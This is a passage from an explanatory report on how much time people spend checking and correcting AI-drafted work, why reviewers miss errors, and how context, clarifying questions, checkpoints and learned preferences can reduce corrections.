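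Software sellers paid for most of these surveys. Zapier sells tools for automating office work, and Workday sells software for managing staff and finances. A company can benefit from publicising a problem that its product might solve. Its figures may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to want a second source.

All three also rely on people's own estimates, and people are poor judges of how AI affects their time. METR's developers misjudged it by about 40 percentage points. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported that a scribe saved them hours each week outside clinic time, but computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The comparison isn't exact because the logs covered only the heaviest users, while the survey covered everyone.

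METR (2026) had the same difficulty with a survey in May. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. An early look at published work by some of the most enthusiastic respondents suggested that their estimates were too high.

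Both of those examples concern time saved, and nobody seems to have tested whether people also misjudge the time they spend on corrections. They could overestimate it because an irritating hour spent fixing a bad draft is easy to remember, or underestimate it because they forget the few minutes they spend reading here and there.

In METR's screen recordings, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Over a 40-hour week made up entirely of similar tasks, that would be roughly 3.6 hours. This is in the same range as the surveys' estimates, so several hours a week is believable for people who use AI heavily. The estimate is a poor guide for someone who asks a model for one brief a month.

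### Work that moves to colleagues

Surveys of people who use AI don't measure the time their colleagues spend dealing with the output. Stanford researchers and BetterUp, a coaching company, asked about that time in a survey on "workslop", which is AI content that looks polished but is empty. In the survey, 40% of US workers said they had received some in the past month.

If each of those people received only one such piece and spent almost two hours on it, the average for all employees in the sample would be about three quarters of an hour a month. Zapier's 4.5 hours a week is about 19 hours a month. On these figures, people spend far more time correcting their own AI output than dealing with bad output from others. But three quarters of an hour is a minimum, and recipients were guessing how long they had spent and, in many cases, whether a colleague had used AI at all.

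Software companies offer better evidence because their systems record who reviews each change and how long it takes. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work records from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times, in order to separate the effect of the tools from general trends.

After firms adopted agents, coding became more productive, but their software output didn't rise as much. Code reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The longer reviews offset some of the time developers saved by finishing changes faster.

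Code reviewers expect to look for problems and have time set aside to do so. Most offices have no such planned check for a brief, so when an analyst sends a manager one with a wrong figure in it, the extra work falls to whoever happens to notice the mistake.

METR's trial may show the same effect. According to Lijo, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on further fixes after a colleague reviewed their code when they were allowed to use AI, and 9.7 minutes when they weren't. The trial had only 16 developers, so the difference could be due to chance.

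### Mental effort

People may welcome a draft that saves no time if it makes the work less tiring. The randomised trial of AI scribes found signs of this. Doctors with DAX Copilot saved no measurable time on their notes, but their ratings of how demanding they found their work fell by about 40 points on a 400-point scale compared with doctors who had no scribe. With Nabla, which did save time, ratings fell by about 32 points, and the interval around that estimate just included zero. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have just received a new tool may rate their work as less demanding.

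Kashiouris and colleagues report a much larger drop in their emergency departments, of 40 points on a 100-point scale. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the survey before the scribe was introduced, and 15 answered it afterwards. The two groups were mostly different people, so the drop could simply reflect who chose to reply.

A weak draft doesn't reduce the workload as much. On the harder videos, the novice describers rated their workload at 45 with a weaker draft and 33 with a better one. Someone who starts with a poor draft has to do much of the writing anyway, and also has to understand the draft and decide what is worth keeping, two steps that aren't needed when starting from a blank page.

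Unlike many office workers, the doctors could also check a scribe's note from fresh memory, because they had just had the conversation it described. The analyst used a model to avoid reading the three filings, so checking each figure means searching for the right table, period and definition. Karen Feigh's description of checking as an effort to regain authority over the work fits the analyst's case better than the doctor's. Results from scribes therefore probably understate how tiring it would be to check the brief.

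## Why reviewers miss errors

An analyst can spend 45 minutes checking a brief and still send it with a wrong figure. To catch the error, the analyst has to suspect that something could be wrong, look at evidence that would reveal it, recognise what the evidence shows, and correct the draft. If the analyst fails at any of these steps, the error stays in the brief.

Suppose the brief gives nine months' revenue as a full year's. An analyst who suspects nothing never opens the filing. Dividing net income by revenue won't reveal the error if both figures cover nine months. The revenue figure matches the one in the filing, so an analyst who opens the filing will catch the error only by reading the column heading too. An analyst who spots the problem could still replace the figure with annual revenue for the wrong year.

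### Where checking breaks down

Dissanayake and colleagues followed up their interviews with an experiment that counted the losses at each step. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the test everyone had to run. The instructions warned that passing this test didn't guarantee correct code. One result was unusable, which left 71 tasks with a hidden defect.

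| Step | Tasks that got this far | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Code had a hidden defect | 71 | |
| Participant checked beyond the required test | 65 | 92% |
| Checks addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Checks produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, so they resolved 28 in total and left 43 in the code.

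In 34 of those 43 tasks, the participant never had evidence that could have revealed the defect. In six, the participant relied only on the required test. In another 23, the participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In the remaining five, the participant tested for a plausible but different problem.

In one task, for example, the agent's code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge was sensible but couldn't expose the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

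Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they had caught the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves about 0.9 points more thorough on the one they caught. However, finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

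The overall 39% success rate applies only to these defects. Participants caught 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. They could also test code by running it, which an analyst can't do with a brief.

### Doctors and planted errors

A simulation with doctors found a similar problem in ordinary prose. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed they were safe to use.

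The doctors in the simulation may have taken less care than usual because no real patient was waiting for their replies. In real practice, doctors also send few drafts unedited. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one hospital system where clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. The simulation's miss rate therefore can't be applied to every reply a hospital sends. But a doctor may edit a draft only to soften its tone, without checking the dose.

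Some of the planted errors were omissions, which might seem harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that nothing in a draft points to what is missing, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. For example, a lawyer who looks up every case cited in a draft can still miss an important case that the draft never mentions.

The doctors' results don't fit that argument well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors. A doctor who reads a patient's question already has some idea of what a good answer should include, just as an analyst who knows that the brief needs nine figures will notice if there are only eight. Omissions are probably hardest to find when the reviewer has no such expectation, for example when a company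 has sold a factory and the analyst hasn't heard about it.

### Fluent text and rare errors

People tend to find text more credible when it is easy to read, as Karen Feigh notes in her essay on the Kansas Press Association site. This shortcut is often reasonable with human writing, because someone who writes a careless sentence may also have been careless with the figures, but it works badly with a language model. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, that a model may hedge a well-supported claim and state an unsupported one flatly.

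A draft can still contain a few clues to where its errors are. Lijo tested an AI reviewer on briefs that each covered three companies, and let it look up only one line of the companies' accounts. It picked the line with the planted error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. This suggests that even a reviewer who notices such clues needs to check more than one figure, though the experiment doesn't show how well people would do.

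Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Feigh notes that airport security screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous, knowing what share were cancerous. When one in ten images was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. When cancerous cells were more common, they missed a smaller percentage of them but raised more false alarms.

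This is partly sensible, because if an image is ambiguous and nine out of ten cells are healthy, "healthy" is the better guess. But the same habit could lead an analyst to accept a slightly odd revenue figure because nearly all the earlier ones were right. It should matter less when the evidence is clear, such as when a figure is 12.4% in the draft and 14.2% in the source. The risk is greater when the figure matches the source but its period or definition is uncertain.

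For this reason, real drafts may be harder to check than test drafts. In the doctors' simulation, 4 of the 18 replies (22%) had errors, while filings contradicted less than 2% of the claims in the investment memos. A reviewer of those memos would see dozens of correct claims for each wrong one.

A majority vote among reviewers didn't solve the problem in the cell experiment. When individuals miss more than half of the rare cases, a majority will usually miss them too. If three people each have a 48.9% chance of spotting a cancerous cell and judge independently, the chance that at least two spot it is 48.4%.

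A better rule is to look again whenever any reviewer objects. If two independent reviewers each had the same 48.9% chance of spotting a problem, at least one would spot it 74% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because people who expect few errors tend to miss the same ones.

### When checking seems not to be worth the effort

People also miss errors because they decide not to look for them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) studied this choice in five experiments. The 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

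On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with or without an explanation. On harder mazes, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers, because following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. They accepted fewer still when the explanations were easier to understand or when they were paid more for a correct answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Lijo's model of how long to check uses the same trade-off, although people in the maze experiments presumably didn't calculate it. Over-reliance is therefore not a fixed human weakness, and an analyst who skips a comparison that takes five minutes might make it if it took ten seconds.

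People at work can find it hard to judge how much checking helps. An analyst who sends an unchecked brief and hears nothing may conclude that it was correct, when the manager just didn't notice the mistake. Each apparent success makes the next check seem less useful. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Feigh adds that checking often produces nothing visible, because the checker may find no errors.

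Reviewers may also leave an error they have found because fixing it takes effort. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake in an AI suggestion when doing so took more work. For example, an analyst might correct one wrong margin but leave a doubtful definition that affects all three companies.

### Reviewing work someone else wrote

An analysis of 86 studies, cited by Feigh, found that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read. So an analyst who wrote the brief herself is more likely to remember that one company reports two versions of operating income.

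Those studies measured memory, so they are only indirect evidence about finding errors. Writers also often overlook their own slips because they read what they meant to write. A new reader may catch a typing error that the author would miss, but is less able to notice that the author chose the wrong source.

A draft can also go beyond what its reviewer knows. In the programming experiment, beginners resolved 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. These percentages are rough because the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. One participant admitted accepting code after understanding its expected output but only part of how it worked.

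Models make it more common for people to review work they couldn't have written alone, because a model can write a competent-looking page on a subject the user doesn't know well. In the experiment with consultants, those with access to GPT-4 gave more wrong answers on a task the model handled badly. An AI's explanations may not help when a reviewer needs them most. Feigh cites a study in which they helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

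### What workers say about thinking critically

Some of these causes appear in Lee and colleagues' survey of 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 examples of this use and said they had thought critically in 555 of them (59%).

For each example, respondents used separate 1-to-5 scales to rate their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, their own ability to do it without AI, and their ability to evaluate the output. Lee and colleagues then estimated how each rating related to critical thinking while holding the others constant.

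| One point more confidence in… | Coefficient | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | −0.69 | about 50% lower |
| Oneself | +0.26 | about 30% higher |
| One's ability to evaluate the output | +0.31 | about 36% higher |

Halving the odds of critical thinking would reduce its chance from the average of 59% to about 42%. Self-confidence had the opposite association and would raise the chance to about 65%. General trust in AI made no measurable difference after adjustment for confidence in the particular task.

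People also explained why they hadn't thought critically, or what made it difficult. They mentioned trust in the AI in 83 responses, described the task as trivial in 55, and cited a lack of time in 44. A sales representative with a daily quota said there wasn't much room to ponder the result. In another 58 responses, people said the output was difficult to inspect, often because they didn't know the subject well enough.

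Eleven people said that checking wasn't part of their job. One used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left verification to colleagues on the same team. That can work well if those colleagues know that nobody else is checking, but if they assume the writer has already checked the text, it may never be compared with a source.

All of this is self-reported. Respondents read examples of what the researchers meant by critical thinking, then judged whether they had done it. Nobody examined their work for errors, so the survey doesn't show how many they missed. It also can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. Someone may trust a model with grammar because it is good at grammar, and then less scrutiny is reasonable. The associations do fit the maze experiments, where people checked more when they had more to gain.

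### What an unedited draft can show

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students tried to make a shopping chatbot fail and reported what they found. They worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. The AI tools suggested ways to test the chatbot, labelled possible failures and drafted reports of three or four sentences. Students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged.

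Park and colleagues found that students submitted 94% of the reports unedited, but the students may still have checked them. As Lee and colleagues point out, a decision not to edit can result from careful thought. If 6% of the reports needed a correction, students who checked every report perfectly would still have submitted 94% unedited. The students had also just had the conversation that each report described, so they could compare the draft with fresh memories.

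Some students apparently didn't read closely. One said of the AI-assisted reports, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." Students also chose the same failure category as the AI in 264 of the 275 cases it flagged, even though some complained that it flagged harmless replies. The median report was 52 words long with AI and 16 without, so students using AI were responsible for much more text in the same 12 minutes. The researchers didn't plant errors in the 150 reports, so these results don't show how many were wrong.

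Heavy editing doesn't prove that someone checked the facts, either. In the programming experiment, how much people typed was unrelated to whether they caught hidden defects. Those who caught a defect spent about 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Participants may have used that time to read or think.

An employer could test whether reviewers check drafts by planting a few known errors and counting how many they catch, with safeguards to keep the errors from reaching a client. Records of which sources a reviewer opened would also help, though a reviewer who opens a filing may still read the wrong column.

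### Substantive review and formal sign-off

In a *substantive review*, someone looks at evidence that could show the draft is wrong and can change or reject it. A *formal sign-off* records that someone approved it. One person can do both, but a signature or a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the signer reviewed the draft. Five lawyers signed the Lexos briefs, and none of them checked the citations properly.

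Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that the literature calls for human oversight without specifying who should review, what evidence they should have, or what authority they have to overrule the system. A workplace rule that "a manager must approve all AI-drafted briefs" leaves all three unspecified if the manager receives only the finished page.

Sign-off still has some value because it settles who is responsible, which can encourage people to check. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 116 people said wanting to avoid a bad outcome led them to think critically. One was a pharmacist who double-checked training records because mistakes could lead to suspension. Similarly, higher pay for accuracy reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment.

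But holding someone responsible doesn't provide missing evidence. The sign-off on the brief would be more useful if the analyst wrote what they did, such as "compared all nine figures with the annual reports; didn't check for one-off gains". The manager would then know what remained unchecked. People could still write this without doing the work, so an employer would need to check a few briefs against their sign-offs.

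### Training, time and authority

Feigh wants accountable workers to have training, time and authority. Training has the best evidence of the three, particularly when it shows people what they missed. Halfway through the programming experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks. They resolved 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to check beyond the required test, but more of their checks addressed the right risk, and they recognised defects more often. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

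Seeing an AI fail seems to make people more alert only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that an occasional reminder that AI makes mistakes won't keep people alert for long.

Training can also counter the effect of rarity. In a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20%. Some people got feedback on practice images with the same share, and others on practice images that were half cancerous. The second group missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work. Analysts could similarly practise on briefs with many planted errors instead of waiting months to see a few real ones. They might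 raise more false alarms afterwards, but resolving a false alarm about a revenue figure takes only another look at the filing.

Knowing the subject probably helps reviewers catch errors more than familiarity with AI does. In the programming experiment, skill in Python was associated with catching defects, but experience with AI agents wasn't. A lesson on how companies define operating income may therefore improve an analyst's checking more than a course on writing prompts.

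Reviewers need more time when a deadline rules out checking, but more time alone doesn't ensure that they find errors. Participants who caught hidden defects spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed them, though some of the difference was the time needed to repair the defect. Participants could stop when they were satisfied with the code, and they still left 43 defects in it. Most stopped because the code seemed fine, and extra time would have helped only if they had known what else to test.

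Every participant in the programming experiment was free to change the code, so the experiment can't measure the effect of authority. It does suggest how much authority alone could achieve. If participants had fixed every defect they recognised, they would have resolved 32 of the 71 instead of 28. If they had also recognised every defect their evidence revealed, they would have resolved 37. Finding the other 34 would have required a different check.

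Authority could matter more in an office, where finding an error can be awkward. An analyst who finds a doubtful margin ten minutes before the manager's meeting can correct it, mark it as unverified or hold the brief back. If the analyst expects a reprimand for anything but a finished page on time, they have little reason to look for errors.

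## Reducing the corrections a draft needs

Preventing an error saves people the time of finding and fixing it, and removes the risk that a reviewer will miss it. Many corrections only supply information the analyst had from the start, such as which year the manager meant. Others repeat a change the analyst made to last month's brief.

### Giving the model what it lacks

The simplest way to avoid such corrections is to attach the three filings, a past brief the manager liked and a line about what the new brief is for. Material of this kind more than halved editing time in the audio-description experiment.

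Leaving the model to ask for missing facts works much less well than supplying them at the start. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four current models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. Each task left out a few facts about the day, for example that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. When the models received all the facts at the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to get the facts from a simulated user.

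The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked about eight questions per task and still produced an unworkable first plan 58% of the time. Part of the trouble was choosing what to ask. In a sweet-making task, for instance, changes in two ingredient prices lowered the profit, but only the change in the price of maltose affected which recipe was best, so asking about the other price did not help in choosing a recipe. Across the tasks, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that did not.

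The test was harsher than office work in one way, because the simulated user answered only specific questions. Asking "Any other constraints?" produced no information, though a colleague might well answer it.

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the user, with the missing facts in front of them. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's. An analyst who rejects a draft can therefore avoid an extra round of corrections by saying what is wrong with it. Much of the research on clarifying questions and learned preferences relies on simulated users, so it may make corrections look easier than they are.

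*Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 software tasks with missing details. Details of the error to be fixed had the strongest association with success, ahead of details about how to implement the change and how the computer was set up. Abstract statements of the goal contributed less. If the same holds for briefs, "last time you took revenue from the nine-month column" would help more than "make sure the figures are accurate".

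### When a question is worth asking

Questions cost time too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, borrow a rule from decision theory. A system should ask if

expected value of acting after the answer − expected value of acting now > cost of the question.

To estimate the left side, the system lists what the user might mean and gives each possibility a probability. It then predicts the likely answers to a question and calculates how much each would improve its best response. A question has no value if its answer wouldn't change the response, however uncertain the system is.

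Suppose there is an 80% chance that the manager wants operating margins under standard accounting rules and a 20% chance that they want adjusted ones. If the model doesn't ask, it should use the standard margins. If that choice is wrong, replacing and checking three margins takes 15 minutes, so asking saves 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes on average. It is worth asking if the analyst can answer in one minute, but not if the analyst needs ten minutes to track down the manager. Asking whether to show revenue in millions or billions isn't worth even one minute if changing the units takes 30 seconds.

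That calculation assumes the analyst notices the wrong margins. If the analyst misses them one time in five, and each miss wastes two hours, a wrong guess wastes 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 120 = 36 minutes on average. Asking the question then saves about seven minutes. Questions are most useful when a wrong guess would be hard to notice.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with different penalties for each question asked. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old. The rule also relies on the model's own probabilities, so if the model wrongly assigns a near-certain probability to one meaning of "last year", it won't ask the user to clarify.

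Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also account for the possibility that the user will correct the response afterwards. The system can learn what the user wants from corrections too, so asking first often brings no benefit when corrections take little effort. Their system asked fewer questions when its simulated users could make corrections, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell, whereas it rose with the other methods.

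Asking about everything didn't help much either. In a second test, with household cooking tasks, the system satisfied about half of the simulated users' preferences. A system that always asked satisfied almost the same share, but asked eleven times as many questions. Giving the first system examples of other users' preferences raised its share to between 56% and 59%. But these simulated users knew what they wanted and could tell when they hadn't got it. An analyst can judge tone, length and layout at a glance, so "draft first, correct later" suits them better than it suits the choice of reporting period.

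### Asking early enough

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that is 30 actions into building a quarterly report when it turns out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To measure the effect of such delays, they removed a piece of information from each request and supplied it at a set point during the work.

| Missing information arrives | Unclear goal | Unclear data source |
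|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The figures are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds on the tasks where timing mattered most. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the agent needs a clear goal within about the first tenth of the work, while the right data source still helps until about halfway. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second rests on a difference between 0.36 and 0.33, and most of the benefit had gone by the 30% mark in both columns. It seems safest to settle both the goal and the data source before the agent starts.

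Models from late 2025 didn't do that on their own. When GPT-5.2 could ask a simulated user for help, it asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li and colleagues instead train a model with two rewards: one for asking only when a request is ambiguous, and one for asking questions whose answers make the correct response more likely. *LHAW* (2026), which uses deliberately incomplete tasks, found that the most common fault was combining several questions into one. The model asked too little in 26% of attempts overall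 and in 48% of those on failed tasks, although harder tasks could explain some of the difference.

For the brief, the analyst can avoid most of this by telling the model to list its assumptions about years, definitions and units before it opens a filing. Reading three or four assumptions takes less than a minute.

### Checkpoints in a long task

An agent can make a mistake even when the request is perfect. If it picks the wrong filing and nobody checks until the page is finished, everything after that choice needs redoing. Pausing for a person to check every step avoids this but wastes time when nothing is wrong.

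Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model to decide where an agent should stop so the user can check its work. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants usually checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to find what went wrong. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

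The model calculates the expected time to finish from any point already known to be correct. It adds the time for the next check to the time for the remaining steps and, if the check finds an error, the time to diagnose, correct and redo the faulty part. It weights each outcome by its probability. For example, if each step succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that the first error comes at the third step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. A program works backwards from the final step to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected time.

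Suppose an agent builds the brief in four steps: choosing the filings and columns, copying the figures, calculating the margins and writing the page. A quick check takes three minutes, diagnosis takes one minute per step inspected, and the agent takes five minutes to redo a step. For simplicity, assume the agent makes at most one mistake and gets the step right the second time.

| Where the mistake is | Check at the end only | Also check after step 2 |
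|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 3 min | 6 min |
| Step 1 | 27 min | 20 min |
| Step 2 | 23 min | 16 min |
| Step 3 | 19 min | 20 min |
| Step 4 | 15 min | 16 min |

The times leave out the agent's first run, the explanation of the mistake and the full comparison with the filings, which take equally long under both schedules. If the mistake is in step 1 and the analyst checks only at the end, the analyst spends three minutes checking, one minute diagnosing the mistake, 20 minutes waiting for the agent to rerun all four steps and three minutes checking again.

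If mistakes are equally likely in the first and second halves, the extra check saves time overall only when more than half of all runs contain a mistake. At the brief's error rate of about 13%, it would waste time. A one-minute look at the chosen filings and columns right after step 1 is much more likely to save time. It saves 16 minutes when the choice is wrong and adds one minute otherwise, so it saves time overall if the agent chooses wrongly more than about 6% of the time.

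Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Checkpoints cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but checkpoints added 4.5% when the error came late. Most participants (81%) preferred checkpoints to a single check at the end.

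Six of the seven tasks each person did contained an error, and the comparison seems to use only those six. The 13.5% is therefore the saving when an agent has gone wrong, not the saving on an average task. The researchers also set the schedules for agents that complete a whole task correctly only about a third of the time, and a more reliable agent needs fewer stops. The agent's work took up 78% of the total time, so someone who does other things while it runs has less to gain.

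The model also assumes that a task has a clear right answer, that errors carry forward, and that a person checking a step will notice if it is wrong. In the study of eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 runs. In two other runs, they downloaded the file and fixed a small error themselves, as an analyst would with a single wrong margin. Checkpoints make most sense for choices that affect the whole page.

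### Editing the plan first

Some systems show their plan before they start, so the user can change it while mistakes are still easy to fix. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better editing tools improve such plans. Its prototype, AMBIPOM, draws a plan as a diagram of linked steps. In the basic version, users could edit steps and links by hand or ask a model to revise the whole plan. The full version also let them ask for changes to a selected part, and it could merge or split steps automatically.

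Thirteen people at an industrial research lab used both versions to repair faulty plans for eight questions, such as finding the average tuition fee at a list of top universities. Automatic merging and splitting made the work feel like less effort. But the final plans were no better than those made with the basic tools, and if anything slightly worse.

One reason may be that the tools made editing easier but didn't help with the harder job of making sure a change in one place still fitted everything else. Participants also checked less as they tired over sessions of 70 to 171 minutes. They inspected intermediate results carefully at first, but later accepted ones that looked plausible. With only 13 participants, all expert users, we can't tell how much the tools would help other people.

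A separate test without users found a similar problem in the models' own revisions. When a model rewrote a whole plan for a maths problem, the new plan gave the right answer 84% of the time. When it saw and rewrote only the selected part, the figure was about 55%, even though the rest of the plan did not change. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may do better. Still, someone who changes "use annual revenue" to "use the latest quarter" should check that the later margin calculation has changed too.

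### Learning from past edits

Every correction contains information about what the analyst wants next time. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues developed a method called CIPHER to use this information (*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, 2024).

After the user edits a draft, CIPHER compares the two versions. If they differ by more than a set amount, it asks a language model to describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, no adjectives". It stores this description with a numerical summary of the document. When a new task arrives, it finds the most similar earlier documents, combines up to five of their stored preferences into one and adds that to the prompt. The language model doesn't change, and the user can read and correct the stored descriptions.

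Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds with GPT-4 simulating the user. It reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with a system that did no learning. A version given the user's true preferences needed only about a fifth as much editing as CIPHER, so learning preferences more accurately could reduce editing much further.

The simulated user wanted different styles for different documents, such as playful language for news stories and bullet points for encyclopedia articles. Two simpler methods inferred one preference and applied it to every document. On summaries, the user had to edit 20% and 35% more with these methods than with no learning. The same could happen to an analyst who edits briefs to be terse for one manager and chatty for another. A system can separate the two styles only if something in the request shows who the reader is.

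Even with separate preferences for different kinds of document, CIPHER could apply part of one style to another. Late in the test, it described the preferred style for film reviews as having "Whimsical Clarity", although the simulated user wanted those reviews to be direct and concise. The whimsy probably came from the user's preferences for other documents.

Real people's edits are harder for a system to learn from than simulated users' edits. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), 30 people each edited ten AI summaries for either children or busy managers. For one group, the system did not learn from the edits. For another, it put past edits into the prompt as examples, and for the third it kept a running list of inferred preferences. With simulated users, both learning methods had done better than no learning after a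 single round. With people, only the running list showed a significant improvement across the ten summaries.

Even that result is doubtful. The group had only eight people, and all of them seemed to have cut sentences and rewritten little or nothing. As they tired, they may have made fewer changes because they cared less, which would look the same as if the drafts had improved.

An inferred preference can also be true but useless. One stored preference was that the user had "shortened the summary significantly". It didn't include the summary's length before or after, so later summaries were no shorter. For the brief, "the analyst changed the operating margin" is equally unhelpful. The analyst may have changed it because the department prefers standard accounting rules, or because the model copied the wrong number. The analyst could clarify this in a few seconds by giving a short reason.

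CIPHER can also reinforce mistakes when reviewers are careless. If a draft comes back with few or no changes, the method treats the preference it used to write the draft as correct and stores it again. But people often leave a draft alone because they haven't read it closely. An analyst who overlooks adjusted margins in one brief could therefore make them more likely to appear in the next.

Companies could also train a model directly on the edits in their records, either for one person or for many. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses ways to do this and tests them with simulated users. Training avoids long prompts, but Gao and colleagues point out that a separate model for every user would be expensive, and that further training can invalidate the safety testing done before release. A wrong lesson is also harder to find and delete in a trained model than in a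 written list.

### What new work leaves to a person

Supplied documents and learned preferences help most when the next task resembles the last one. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that new work will always need human input. The argument treats a task as a series of decisions, some of which the AI can't predict from what it already knows. A person has to specify those. People also spend some effort on each decision to check the result, correct errors and divide up the work, so

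human effort = (share of new decisions + checking + correcting + dividing up) × number of decisions.

Each term in the brackets is an average effort per decision. Better AI makes these terms smaller, but if any of them stays above zero, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. This conclusion depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One instruction can settle many decisions, so people have less to specify |
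| Each decision is either routine or new | The AI guesses some new ones correctly, but effort still grows with the size of the task |
| Someone has to inspect the output | Automatic tests can take over much of the checking |
| People know what they want in advance | People who work it out as they go have to stay involved throughout |
| The AI doesn't learn during the task | Later decisions need less input than earlier ones |

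Liang thinks the last assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose the first decision certainly needs human input, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of needing it, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. A task with 100 decisions would need about five inputs, and a task with 1,000 would need only seven or eight.

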